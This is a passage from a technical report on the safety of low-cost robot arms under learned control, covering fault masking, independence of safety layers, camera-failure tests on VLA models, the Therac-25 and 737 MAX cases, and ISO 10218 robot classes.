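| Push a battery into a remote control | 96% |
| Put a shoe on a model foot and fasten it | 92% |
| Open a ziploc bag | 88% |
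| Open a small condiment cup | 84% |
| Cut a piece of tape and hang it on a box | 64% |
| Thread a velcro tie through a loop | 20% |

These are good results for such arms, and none of the earlier learning methods the team tried on these tasks completed a single trial. The velcro task shows the limits of correcting errors by sight. The loop is 3 millimetres wide, and an error of a few millimetres in the first grasp can grow to more than 10 by the time the tie reaches the loop. The tie was black against a dark background and took up only a small part of each image, so its exact position was hard to determine.

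Zhao and colleagues compared learning methods but not arms, so their experiment doesn't show how much the policy made up for the arms' imprecision. Some of the compensation probably came from the demonstrations rather than the cameras. A person who watches the gripper while steering it into place corrects for that arm's errors without thinking about them, and the recorded commands include those corrections. A policy that reproduces those commands on the same arms depends more on the arms' repeatability (1 millimetre) than on their accuracy (5 to 8 millimetres). It might do worse on another pair of arms with different errors.

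Learning did not make up for ALOHA's weak motors, which produced too little torque to lift heavy objects, twist open a sealed bottle of water or pull off a tight marker cap. Each working arm has a payload of 750 grams. Reliability was also a problem. Zhao and colleagues chose parts that researchers could easily replace when the robot "inevitably" broke. Its successor, *ALOHA 2* (2024), was designed to be more robust because fragile hardware can limit how much data a laboratory collects.

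ALOHA's policy would react slowly to a person. From each observation, it predicts the next 100 commands, which cover two seconds of motion at 50 commands a second. It makes a new prediction at every step and averages all the predictions that apply to the current moment, giving older ones at least as much weight as newer ones. If a hand enters the camera's view, about one second passes before predictions that take it into account make up half of the average. The averaging makes the motion smoother and slightly raised the success rate in simulation. It suits tasks with a stationary target, such as a battery slot, but an arm working beside people would need a faster way to stop.

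### Who decides how stiff the arm is

Many policies don't command torque directly. They set a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller computes the torque:

τ = K_p(q_d − q) + K_d(q̇_d − q̇) + g(q)

Here q is the joint's actual angle, q_d is the target angle, a dot marks a speed, and g(q) is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. The constants K_p and K_d are the controller's gains. K_p acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and K_d acts like a damper that slows it. Engineers usually choose a low K_p for an arm that should give way on contact, so a low K_p might naturally be treated as a protection.

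In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) found that the learned policy matters more than the gains in determining how stiffly the arm behaves. They trained one policy with soft gains to hold a pose while random forces pushed the arm. Its reward fell steeply with any deviation, and the arm resisted as a stiff one would. They trained another policy with stiff gains, a more forgiving reward and a penalty for abrupt changes of command, and the arm yielded.

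For example, suppose a person's forearm blocks the robot's arm half a metre from a joint, and the gain K_p is 50 newton-metres per radian. A target 0.1 radians beyond the forearm produces a torque of 5 newton-metres, which pushes on the forearm with 10 newtons. If the policy moves the target to 0.6 radians beyond the forearm, the push rises to 60 newtons at the same gain. With a gain ten times as high, a policy that keeps the target within 0.01 radians of the joint's actual angle pushes with at most 10 newtons. A soft gain reduces the force produced by a given target error, but the policy can still choose a target far enough away to use the motor's full torque.

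Bronars and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which gains make policies easier to train. For imitation learning, they simulated demonstrations with nearly identical movements for every gain setting, so that only the commands differed. They then trained policies on these demonstrations and ran each 100 times per setting. In all six tasks they tested statistically, soft and heavily damped gains gave significantly higher success rates. The policies trained with these gains predicted the demonstrated commands less accurately, but the soft controller turned each error into a smaller movement. The result held on a real Franka Research 3, with 100 new demonstrations at each of four extreme settings. To check how gains affect the people who collect such data, the researchers also had 12 volunteers push a box by remote control in 1,297 trials, and the volunteers did about as well with soft gains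 as with stiff ones.

This partly supports the case for compliant robots, since the setting that helps imitation learning most also reduces the force a robot applies when it makes an ordinary mistake. But most developers don't seem to use this setting. Bronars and colleagues examined several large collections of robot data and found that the arms followed their commands closely, which suggests stiff gains.

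Policies trained by trial and error succeeded more than 99 percent of the time at all four extremes in seven tasks, after the team had tuned the training for each setting. Transfer from simulation to the real arm was harder. Stiff, heavily damped gains made the simulated joints match the real ones most closely, but policies trained with them often made the real arm shake. The controller was stable when it followed smooth commands, so the shaking came from the policy and the controller reacting to each other. Varying the simulated body by up to 10 percent during training did not stop the shaking. Across all gain settings, 21.8 percent of runs ended in shaking when the policy issued 100 commands a second and 5.0 percent when it issued 10. However, issuing fewer commands a second also makes the robot slower to respond to anything new.

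The real tests used a precise arm, so they don't show how policies handle loose gears. Like the ALOHA experiments, they mainly measured whether the robot completed its task. Bronars and colleagues also recorded completion times, operators' ratings and the difference between simulated and real motion. These measures don't show how hard an arm would press on a person, whether the contact would injure anyone or how quickly the gears wear. For example, a policy that inserts 96 percent of batteries may still use more force than necessary every time.

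### What a builder can leave out

Learned control can replace much of an arm's precision and probably some of its stiffness. Neither does much to protect people, so this saving alone supports only a weak version of the premise that learned controllers let builders leave out protective properties. These experiments don't show that an arm can do without a slip clutch or a hard stop. A builder may still leave them out to save money, but that decision has little to do with learning.

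The premise is stronger for sensors that serve both the task and safety, such as a second encoder. If a learned controller can use camera images to correct for gear play and skipped belts well enough for the task, the builder has less reason to pay for that encoder, even though a safety controller could use it.

Learned compliance can also replace physical compliance. A policy can make a stiffly controlled arm yield, so a builder could use highly geared joints and rely on training to make them gentle. In ordinary use, such an arm might feel much like a light, backdrivable one. As with the humanoid Sprout, though, that gentleness would not protect anyone from the policy's errors or from the first impact.

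### How compensation hides faults

Robots wear out, and a policy that corrects errors also corrects the ones that come from wear. Fault masking means that this compensation hides a developing fault from the people or monitors who should notice it. Suppose a healthy joint motor can produce 12 newton-metres, the daily task needs 6, and the motor gradually weakens so that it delivers only a fraction of whatever the policy commands. Suppose also that the motor does the braking and that, at full strength, it stops the arm from 1 metre per second in 15 centimetres. Leaving out gravity and friction, the decline looks like this:

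| Motor strength | Command needed for the task | Result | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 N m | Normal | 15 cm |
| 75% | 8 N m | Normal | 20 cm |
| 60% | 10 N m | Normal | 25 cm |
| 50% | 12 N m | Normal | 30 cm |
| 40% | 15 N m, more than the maximum | Failure | 38 cm |

Someone who monitors only a robot's task performance will see no problem until the robot suddenly fails at the task. By then, its braking distance has doubled, and a protective stop designed for a braking distance of 15 centimetres may no longer keep the arm away from a person.

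In January 1997, for example, ice built up on Comair Flight 3272 as it approached Detroit. The autopilot compensated for the ice, which hid its effects from the crew. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft crashed, killing all 29 people on board. *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026) cites a later case, the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. Investigators attributed that crash to accumulated faults together with overcompensation and delayed reactions by the control systems.

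Neither aircraft had a learned policy, and any feedback loop can mask faults, including the ordinary controller in each joint of a conventional robot. But that controller corrects only the errors its own encoder can measure, while a policy with a camera can also correct errors that the encoders miss. If a belt skips a tooth, as can happen in the Blue arm, a robot running a conventional program misses every part and someone calls a technician. A policy guided by a camera may correct the error and keep working. Meanwhile, a safety controller that relies on the motor's encoder uses the wrong position when it enforces limits on where the arm may go.

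van Beers and colleagues demonstrated masking in flight. They trimmed the propeller blades of a small drone with a conventional controller and had it hover and follow set paths. With 10 percent of one propeller's blade tips missing, the drone flew almost exactly as it did undamaged. At 15 percent it sometimes went out of control in demanding manoeuvres, and near 30 percent it did so consistently. A similar drone with a more tolerant controller could still hover at 55 percent. Greater tolerance allows a machine to keep working with more damage, which is useful, but it also means that more damage can accumulate before anyone sees a problem.

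Masking can also hide a fault from a monitor designed to find it. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* concerns sensor faults in building ventilation, where a control loop adjusts the air until a faulty thermometer shows the normal temperature. One check for such faults had an AUC of 0.33 to 0.53. AUC is the probability that the check rates a faulty case as more suspicious than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Comparing the thermometer with related sensors worked better, because the loop had returned the faulty reading to normal without restoring its usual relationship to the other readings.

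### Robots with weakened joints

Several groups have recently trained policies to keep robots working with failing joints. Zhang and colleagues did this in simulation for a simple two-legged walker, the four-legged Unitree Go2, the two-legged Cassie and a Franka Panda arm. They reduced the strength of selected joints to 70, 50, 30 or 0 percent, and compared a policy trained only on a healthy robot with two trained on weakened robots, one with an estimate of joint health and one without.

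| Task | Trained on a healthy robot | Trained on weakened robots | With a health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 on flat ground (reward) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie on flat ground (reward) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Panda stacking cubes (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Panda opening a cabinet drawer (success) | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

The estimate clearly helped the robots, especially the walking ones. In one test, the team weakened five of the Go2's joints after 1.5 seconds. The robot lost its balance under the policy trained on a healthy robot but kept walking under the policy with the estimate. An owner who saw it only under the second policy might not realise anything was wrong.

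That is a plausible case of masking, but the study didn't measure it. The table compares policies on weakened robots, so it doesn't show how close each came to a healthy robot's performance. An observer would easily notice a problem in a robot that stacked cubes successfully only 27 percent of the time. A direct test would weaken a joint gradually and record when an observer first notices a decline and when the robot can no longer stop or hold a load as designed. The longer the robot stays unable to do so without anyone noticing, the more dangerous the masking.

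Other recent studies also focus on keeping the robot moving. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes tests in simulation and on a real four-legged robot with one front leg, one hind leg or both hind legs disabled, and measures walking performance by total reward. Training encourages the robot to shift its weight toward the healthy legs when one leg fails. A failed leg is easy to see, so this work is less relevant to masking than tests on a joint that slowly loses strength would be. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) examines whether a policy compensates better when its network reflects how the robot's parts fit together.

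### Finding wear from the same data

A learned controller can also make wear easier to find, because compensating for wear takes extra effort, much of which the robot already records. In the example of the weakening motor, the task still looks normal at 75 percent strength, but the command has risen from 6 to 8 newton-metres. Someone monitoring the commands could order a repair long before the task fails.

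Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues tested this idea in simulation with a conventional controller in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*. They added a growing drift to the measured output of a simple system. The tracking error, the gap between the measured output and its target, barely changed, while the controller's effort rose steadily. Their monitor learns the normal relationship between error and effort from 100 seconds of healthy operation, then looks for a lasting departure from it. It raised no alarm in a healthy run and detected a small drift after roughly 35 to 60 seconds, depending on the statistical test. The method needs no additional sensors.

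The drone experiments gave a less clear result. van Beers and colleagues measured how strongly each rotor's speed resembled its own speed a moment earlier, because a system that is losing stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This measure rose with damage. A random value from the damaged flights is higher than one from the undamaged flights 76 percent of the time at 15 percent damage, but only 59 percent of the time at 10 percent damage, when chance would give 50 percent. The earliest warning is therefore weak, and wind makes moderate damage harder to recognise. The measure also doesn't show how far the drone is from losing control. It did reveal unintended differences between rotors, which van Beers and colleagues attribute partly to uneven build quality.

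HealthNet produces an even more direct signal because it estimates the strength of every joint. A maker could record these estimates and require a repair when one falls below a threshold such as 0.8. A policy that learns to tolerate weak joints without estimating their strength provides no comparable number. So far, Zhang and colleagues have tested HealthNet only on simulated joints that lose strength in one way, and they leave locked joints, delays and sensor faults to future work.

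On a general-purpose robot, the main difficulty is telling wear from a heavier load, because a motor draws more current both when its gearbox is worn and when the robot picks up a full saucepan. Baldo and colleagues could attribute the extra effort to drift because the rest of their simulation stayed the same. A robot could come close to those conditions by making the same unloaded movement every morning and comparing the current with what it drew when new. The test should also include a stop from full speed, since braking distance can grow while the robot's daily work still looks normal. In a factory, a technician can read the results and take the arm out of service, but a home robot has no technician, so its maker has to decide in advance which result will disable it.

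## When two safety layers are independent

A robot may have a learned policy that steers its arm around people and a separate program that stops the arm when a person comes too close. If both use the same camera, the two safety layers are not independent, because a single camera fault can disable both. The more often the stop program fails at the same time as the policy, the less safety it adds.

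### What engineers mean by independence

Chemical plant engineers handle this problem with layers of protection analysis. They estimate how often an initiating event occurs, such as a valve sticking open, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails when the plant needs it. The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines an independent layer as one that can stop the accident without being impaired by the initiating event or any other layer. For the arm at the workbench, the initiating event is the dangerous command, so the policy that issued it cannot count as a layer against it.

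A safety layer that works correctly can still impair another. If a protective stop locks the brakes while the arm is pressing a hand against the bench, a function that backs the arm away on contact can no longer act. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, adds that a layer must respond in time even when other layers have failed. Suppose an engineer designs a contact-triggered stop on the assumption that a speed monitor has slowed the arm to 0.25 metres per second. If the monitor fails and the arm makes contact at 1 metre per second, the same braking force takes 16 times the distance to stop it.

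Independence differs from redundancy, which means having two or more copies of the same component, such as two identical encoders on a joint. Redundancy works well against random failures but not against design errors, because every copy contains them. Diversity means using different methods for the same purpose, such as a laser scanner and a pressure-sensitive cover on the arm. The scanner may miss a person whose dark coat reflects too little laser light, but the coat doesn't affect the cover. Diverse layers can still be dependent, for example if the scanner and the cover share a power supply.

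*Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* uses a gas pipeline to distinguish layers that share a component from layers that share none but can still be disabled together by one event, called a common-cause failure. According to the paper, treating such layers as independent may be too optimistic, but giving them no credit is too pessimistic. A stop that shares a camera with the policy still protects people when the policy is wrong but the camera works.

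### How shared causes change the numbers

If two layers each fail once in 100 demands, and their failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Engineers allow for shared causes with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of each layer's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other layer. If p is each layer's probability of failing on demand, the probability that both fail is about

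βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers the shared causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about eleven times the figure for independent layers.

| β | Probability that both layers fail | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
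| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 50 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times |

If a dangerous command comes once a year, a β of 0.1 shortens the average time between joint failures from 10,000 years to about 925. Adding a third layer that the same cause disables would barely help, because the probability of joint failure would be 0.001 + 0.009³, only 7 percent lower than with two layers. Better components also help less than they would if the layers were independent. If each layer failed only once in 1,000 demands and β stayed at 0.1, both would fail together about once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in a million for independent layers.

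Two layers can fail together without sharing any part, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose a policy and a person detector run on separate computers with separate cameras, and each misses a person once in 100 encounters. Suppose also that 2 percent of encounters happen in dim light, where each misses the person 40 percent of the time, and that misses are rare in the rest. Both then fail in about 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0032 of encounters. That is 32 times the 0.0001 expected from independent layers, although no component has broken and neither system affects the other. These figures are invented, but any condition that makes both networks more likely to miss a person will raise the joint failure rate.

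### What a policy and its safeguards may share

A learned policy and the protection around it can have several things in common, and each needs a different remedy.

| Shared item | Event that affects both | Protection that would survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The image freezes or goes black | A laser scanner with its own wiring |
| Computer | The processor stalls | A separate safety controller |
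| Power supply | The voltage drops | A brake that closes when power fails |
| Training data | The data has no people lying on the floor | A pressure-sensitive cover |
| Reading of the scene | The network takes a sleeve for a cloth | A weak motor or a slip clutch |

Makers can separate computers and power supplies by familiar means. A shared power supply isn't always a problem, because a stop that engages when the voltage drops will still work when power is lost, as long as stopping leaves the robot in a safe state.

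Shared training data and shared interpretations of the scene are harder to notice because a wiring diagram doesn't show them. A builder might train a person detector on the same recordings as the policy, or use the same pretrained vision network for both. The two programs could then overlook the same people, even when running on separate computers. Adding an instruction such as "stay away from hands" to a vision-language-action (VLA) model creates even less separation, because the network that has to follow the instruction is the same one that may miss the hand.

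Physical limits have none of these weaknesses, so they matter more in a robot under learned control than their modest effect on everyday accidents might suggest. If a builder replaces a physical limit with a monitored one, the safety function needs its own sensors and computer to be comparably independent.

### When one camera fails

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested what two VLA models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T from NVIDIA, do when a camera fails. The models controlled a simulated arm with two cameras, one showing the whole scene and one on the wrist. The researchers disturbed one camera at a time, either replacing its image with a black one or repeating the last image from before the fault. The other camera and the gripper position readings kept working.

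Each model ran 450 episodes per condition. With both cameras working, π0.5 completed 93 percent of its tasks and GR00T completed 99 percent. When the wrist image was black from the start, π0.5 completed 13 percent and GR00T 12 percent. When the image was frozen, π0.5 completed 4 percent and GR00T completed none.

The second camera was therefore a poor backup. In a further test, Suh and colleagues hid only the objects from the wrist camera, leaving them visible to the scene camera, and the success rate fell to 0–3 percent. Two cameras are redundant only if the robot can do the job with either one. If it needs both, and each fails once in 100 runs, about two runs in 100 have a camera fault, twice as many as with a single camera.

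For one group of ten tasks, the team also recorded what the arm did physically. These are the results for π0.5 over 150 episodes per condition, with the fault present from the start:

| Camera input | Tasks completed | Episodes with sustained force above 100 N | Episodes with a joint over its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 95.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
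| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

A frozen image was far more dangerous than a black one. GR00T showed the same pattern, with sustained force in 28 percent of episodes with a frozen wrist image and 3.3 percent with a black one. One plausible reason is that a frozen image keeps showing the gripper short of its target, so the policy keeps commanding movement toward it. The danger also built up gradually. During the first second, the commands had almost the same direction as with working cameras, but a few seconds later the two directions were almost unrelated. A monitor for sudden changes in the commands would have had little to detect at first.

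The force measurements are a rough guide to injury. They include the arm pressing on itself or on a fixture, miss brief peaks between samples, and involve no people. Failed episodes also tend to run longer, which gives more time for something to go wrong. When the wrist image froze only after the gripper had closed, sustained force occurred in 2 percent of π0.5's episodes. Even so, a fault that makes a harmless arm push with more than 100 newtons in a third of episodes is an initiating event, and a safeguard needs to be independent of it.

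A person detector that used the same frozen feed would be useless. If the bench was empty when the image froze, the detector would still report it empty after a worker had reached in. A simple program can easily recognise a black image, but it will miss a frozen one unless it checks that new images keep arriving.

Suh and colleagues confirmed part of the pattern on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. They tested two versions of π0.5 under five camera conditions, with ten trials for each combination. The version that received joint positions succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen scene image and none with either wrist camera fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have. Unlike the simulated arm, the real one did not consistently come closer to its joint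 limits when an image froze.

The team also tried to make the policies more tolerant of camera faults. Training π0.5 on occasional black images raised its success rate with a frozen scene camera from 2.7 to 53 percent. In a version without position readings, training with a black wrist image made excessive joint speeds rarer when the wrist camera froze, but raised the share of time the arm spent touching the wrong objects from 5.9 to 10 percent. Another method replaced the faulty camera's input with an average of normal inputs. With a black scene image, this raised the success rate from 23 to 65 percent, but the arm displaced other objects in 13.3 percent of episodes, up from 6.7 percent. These methods make the policy more useful after a fault, but they don't make it an independent safety layer, and they can hide the fact that a camera is broken.

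### Therac-25: the same error with and without hardware

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records. The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron current about 100 times as strong at a metal target. A cone-shaped filter then weakened the resulting beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received far too much radiation.

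The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software to position the turntable and check it.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. She finished the edit within the eight seconds the software took to set the machine's magnets. One part of the program registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, but another part did not detect it and kept the X-ray settings. Simulations later indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, compared with the prescribed 180 rads.

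The overdose beam was so intense that it saturated the chambers measuring the dose, and they gave a low reading. The console showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. In April the same error killed another patient at the same clinic. The dose monitor was a separate piece of hardware, but the initiating event disabled it, so it wasn't an independent layer against this accident.

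After these accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same error in the software of the Therac-20. Students there often edited the settings in unusual ways, and the machine would blow fuses and trip breakers, sometimes three times a week. Its protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, and nobody was injured. Few accident histories allow such a direct comparison of the same software error with and without independent hardware. The fuses also hid the error, because people treated blown fuses as a nuisance until the deaths in Texas gave them a reason to investigate.

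A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed a button at that moment, and the patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Correcting only the Tyler error would not have prevented this. AECL then agreed to add a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position.

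AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure. In beta-factor terms, the analysis added up the small probabilities of separate hardware failures but omitted the term for shared causes, which was by far the larger one in this machine.

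The comparison with the Therac-20 is good evidence that a hardware limit on a robot can prevent injuries from undiscovered software errors. It is weaker evidence about whether cheap bodies are dangerous, because a beam that destroys tumours has to be strong enough to injure, while a robot builder can often choose a motor too weak to hurt anyone. AECL could also find and correct the faulty lines of code, which isn't possible when a learned policy misreads a scene.

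A hardware safety layer can also lose its independence while remaining in place. In the 30-year retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that systems still have. A robot's brake has this weakness if it closes only when the computer that runs the policy commands it to.

### Boeing 737 MAX: software that corrected the aircraft's handling

The Boeing 737 MAX is more like a robot with a cheap body, because Boeing used software to compensate for a change in the machine itself. To compete with Airbus, Boeing fitted larger, more efficient engines to an existing design. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the wings sat too low to hang the new engines in the old place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In steep manoeuvres the aircraft then tended to pitch up, and the controls felt less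 smooth than the rules required. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings. These did not work well enough, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

MCAS used measurements of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use was faulty and read too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until each aircraft crashed.

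Boeing had counted on pilots as the next safety layer, to recognise and correct such a fault, but they were not independent of the sensor. The US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), found that the sensor's failure caused several other effects in the cockpit at once, and that neither crew managed to deal with these and the moving stabiliser together. If a pilot corrected the nose with the electric trim switch, releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. After repeated stabiliser movements, the pilots could no longer counter the effect with the control column. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* adds that neither aircraft had an indicator to warn of a possible sensor failure, and that Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots on MCAS.

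Boeing had evidence that this layer was weak. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2016, the company raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An earlier MCAS, on the KC-46 military tanker, used at least two sensors, had limited power and acted only once per activation, and the pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the controls.

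The repairs mostly restored these protections. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, acts once for each high-angle event, and stops before it uses up the pilots' ability to raise the nose. Another monitor compares the flight computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands, so safety no longer depends on how quickly a pilot reacts. If the sensors disagree, MCAS switches off. This is acceptable because, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, pilots don't need MCAS to fly the aircraft.

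Comparing two identical sensors is a form of redundancy, so it catches only faults that affect one of them. A repair shop had introduced an error into the Lion Air aircraft's sensor without noticing. If the shop had put the same error into both sensors, both would have given the same wrong angle and the comparison would have missed it. The FAA's list of changes therefore also includes an independent check after each repair.

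The MCAS case shows that software that corrects for a machine's body can itself become a hazard if it has a lot of power and relies on one sensor. A learned policy that corrects for a robot's loose gears may be able to command full torque from every motor. The comparison is limited, because MCAS followed a fixed rule and was meant for rare conditions, while a learned policy commands every movement. Switching off the policy leaves nothing controlling the arm, but an arm on a bench can usually just stop, while an aircraft in flight cannot.

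### Fighters that depend on their computers

Some aircraft depend on computers far more than the 737 MAX does. The F-16 fighter is deliberately somewhat unstable in subsonic flight, which makes it more agile. When a gust lifts its nose, the disturbance tends to grow, so electronic controls have to correct it continuously, faster than a pilot could. These fly-by-wire controls use electrical signals in place of mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces. The F-16 has flown this way since the 1970s, which shows that a machine can rely on control instead of a stable body without being unacceptably dangerous.

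Its designers made up for the loss with four parallel control channels. When two channels disagree, the disagreement reveals a fault but not which channel has it. That is enough for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. An unstable fighter has to keep its controls working, so it needs at least three channels to identify the faulty one. If each of three channels fails independently once in 1,000 flights, at least two fail on the same flight about three times in a million. If a tenth of the failures affect all the channels at once, that rate rises about 34-fold, to about one in 10,000.

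Identical channels share their design errors, and using channels of different designs helps with this. The X-29, a much less stable experimental aircraft of the 1980s, had three digital computers with three analogue ones as backup, so a programming error in the digital computers could not disable the backup. Fighter pilots also have ejection seats, a layer that works even when the aircraft is lost, but a person beside a falling humanoid has no equivalent protection.

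Robot builders can only partly copy a fighter's redundant flight-control channels. Four copies of a learned policy that receive the same image will make the same mistake, so voting cannot expose it. Policies trained separately might make different mistakes, but they may also disagree when all of them are right. If one policy would move the gripper to the left of a cup and another to the right, averaging them sends it into the cup. A fighter's channels avoid this problem because they all calculate the same known response to the same motion. A robot's joint angles, speeds and contact forces also have a single correct value, so the robot can compare separate measurements of them as a fighter does. That requires second encoders and force sensors, which builders of cheap arms tend to leave out.

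## Limits on force and speed

An arm has a physical speed limit if its motors and gears cannot move it faster than 250 millimetres per second, but only a monitored limit if it could reach 2 metres per second and a safety controller stops it at that lower speed. Under the current edition of ISO 10218-1, the maker of an arm with the physical limit can use less reliable safety functions, provided that the arm is also light and weak.

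### Class I and Class II

The foreword of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) lists the division of robots into Class I and Class II among the main changes since 2011. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, analysed the final draft for Inail, Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents. A Class I robot has to meet three conditions:

- Its moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms.
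- The working end of the arm can reach at most 250 millimetres per second.
- The arm can press with at most 50 newtons.

Every other industrial robot belongs to Class II. The conditions for Class I apply to what the arm can do "without being limited by robot or safety functions", so ISO is in effect using a version of the worst-command test. A software cap therefore cannot move a strong arm into Class I, however reliable the software is. The maker would have to fit weaker motors, slower gears or lighter links.

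The safety functions of a Class I robot need only PL b or SIL 1, while those of a Class II robot generally need PL d or SIL 2. The 2011 edition required every industrial robot to meet PL d with a category 3 structure, in which no single fault disables the safety function, or the equivalent at SIL 2. For Class II, the new edition also accepts a simpler structure if the PFH is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, or about one dangerous failure in 258 years of continuous operation. PL b allows a PFH of almost 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous failure in 11 years. A Class I robot's protective stop may fail about 23 times as often as that Class II limit allows, and it can use a single channel without self-checking.

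That is reasonable if a failed stop does little harm. Ten kilograms moving at 250 millimetres per second carry 0.31 joules, about as much as a 1-kilogram bag of sugar gains by falling 3 centimetres. If the arm then traps a hand, it presses with no more than 50 newtons. Ferraro and colleagues note that this is below the pain threshold for every body part that University of Mainz researchers tested.

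A Class II arm may move just as slowly when people are near. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the companion standard ISO 10218-2 also caps "reduced speed" at 250 millimetres per second, but the safety function that enforces the cap has a default level of PL d. ISO therefore demands less of the control system when the robot's body is weak, but not when software restrains a strong one. This supports the premise that some physical properties limit harm whatever the controller commands. A builder who replaces a weak body with a strong one under software control should also spend more on safety electronics.

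### How few robots qualify

IBF Solutions says Class I is intended for "very weak robots" and expects the vast majority of robots to fall into Class II. None of the cheap research arms with a known top speed would qualify for Class I. ARMADA's arm is light enough but can move about 25 times as fast as the class allows. Blue's gripper can reach about 14 times the speed limit, and even the tiny TinyARM-X can reach three times the limit.

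This objection to ISO's dividing line is fair. A half-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second carries 0.25 joules, less than the heaviest permitted Class I robot at its top speed, yet it would belong to Class II. The light, fast designs that advocates of compliant robots consider safest fall into Class II despite their low mass. Ferraro and colleagues would like studies of when a Class I robot is safer than a Class II robot, and suggest adding criteria that identify low-risk uses as safe by design.

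For a robot on a moving base, the mass of the base counts too, which puts most mobile robots in Class II. A humanoid such as NEO, at 30 kilograms, would also be in Class II, although the ISO 10218 series covers only workplaces that admit working adults and exclude the public.

The 50-newton condition requires a physical test of how hard the arm can clamp something downward and sideways. The final draft assumes a contact area of at least 0.5 square centimetres, which gives a pressure of at most 50/0.5 = 100 newtons per square centimetre. Ferraro and colleagues say this is also below the pain threshold, but they found a contact area of 1 square centimetre elsewhere in the draft and asked for clarification. The smaller area is the more cautious assumption because it doubles the pressure for the same force.

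Neither figure covers the tool, because ISO 10218-1 applies to the arm without its gripper. A Class I robot with a knife can cut someone badly, since a blade pressed with 50 newtons against 0.01 square centimetres of skin exerts a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre.

The integrator, the company that combines an arm and a tool into a finished machine, therefore has to work out what performance level (PL) the whole machine needs. Suppose the job calls for a protective stop at PL d, the default in ISO 10218-2. The integrator buys a Class I arm with a stop at PL b and a gripper with a stop at PL c. If the protective stop works only when both the arm and the gripper stop, the combination reaches PL b at best by the standard's simplified method, even with a better gripper, because the arm's stop is only PL b.

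Improving the arm's own stop may be impossible. Ferraro and colleagues explain that the most basic circuit structure cannot exceed PL b, and that a single channel made of well-tried components can reach PL c at most. For PL d, the arm needs a circuit that tests itself or has a second channel. The integrator can instead add an external safety function independent of the arm's, or justify a lower level with a more comprehensive risk assessment. A builder who saves money with a weak arm and simple electronics may therefore be unable to use it for welding or cutting because of the electronics, even though its motors are strong enough.

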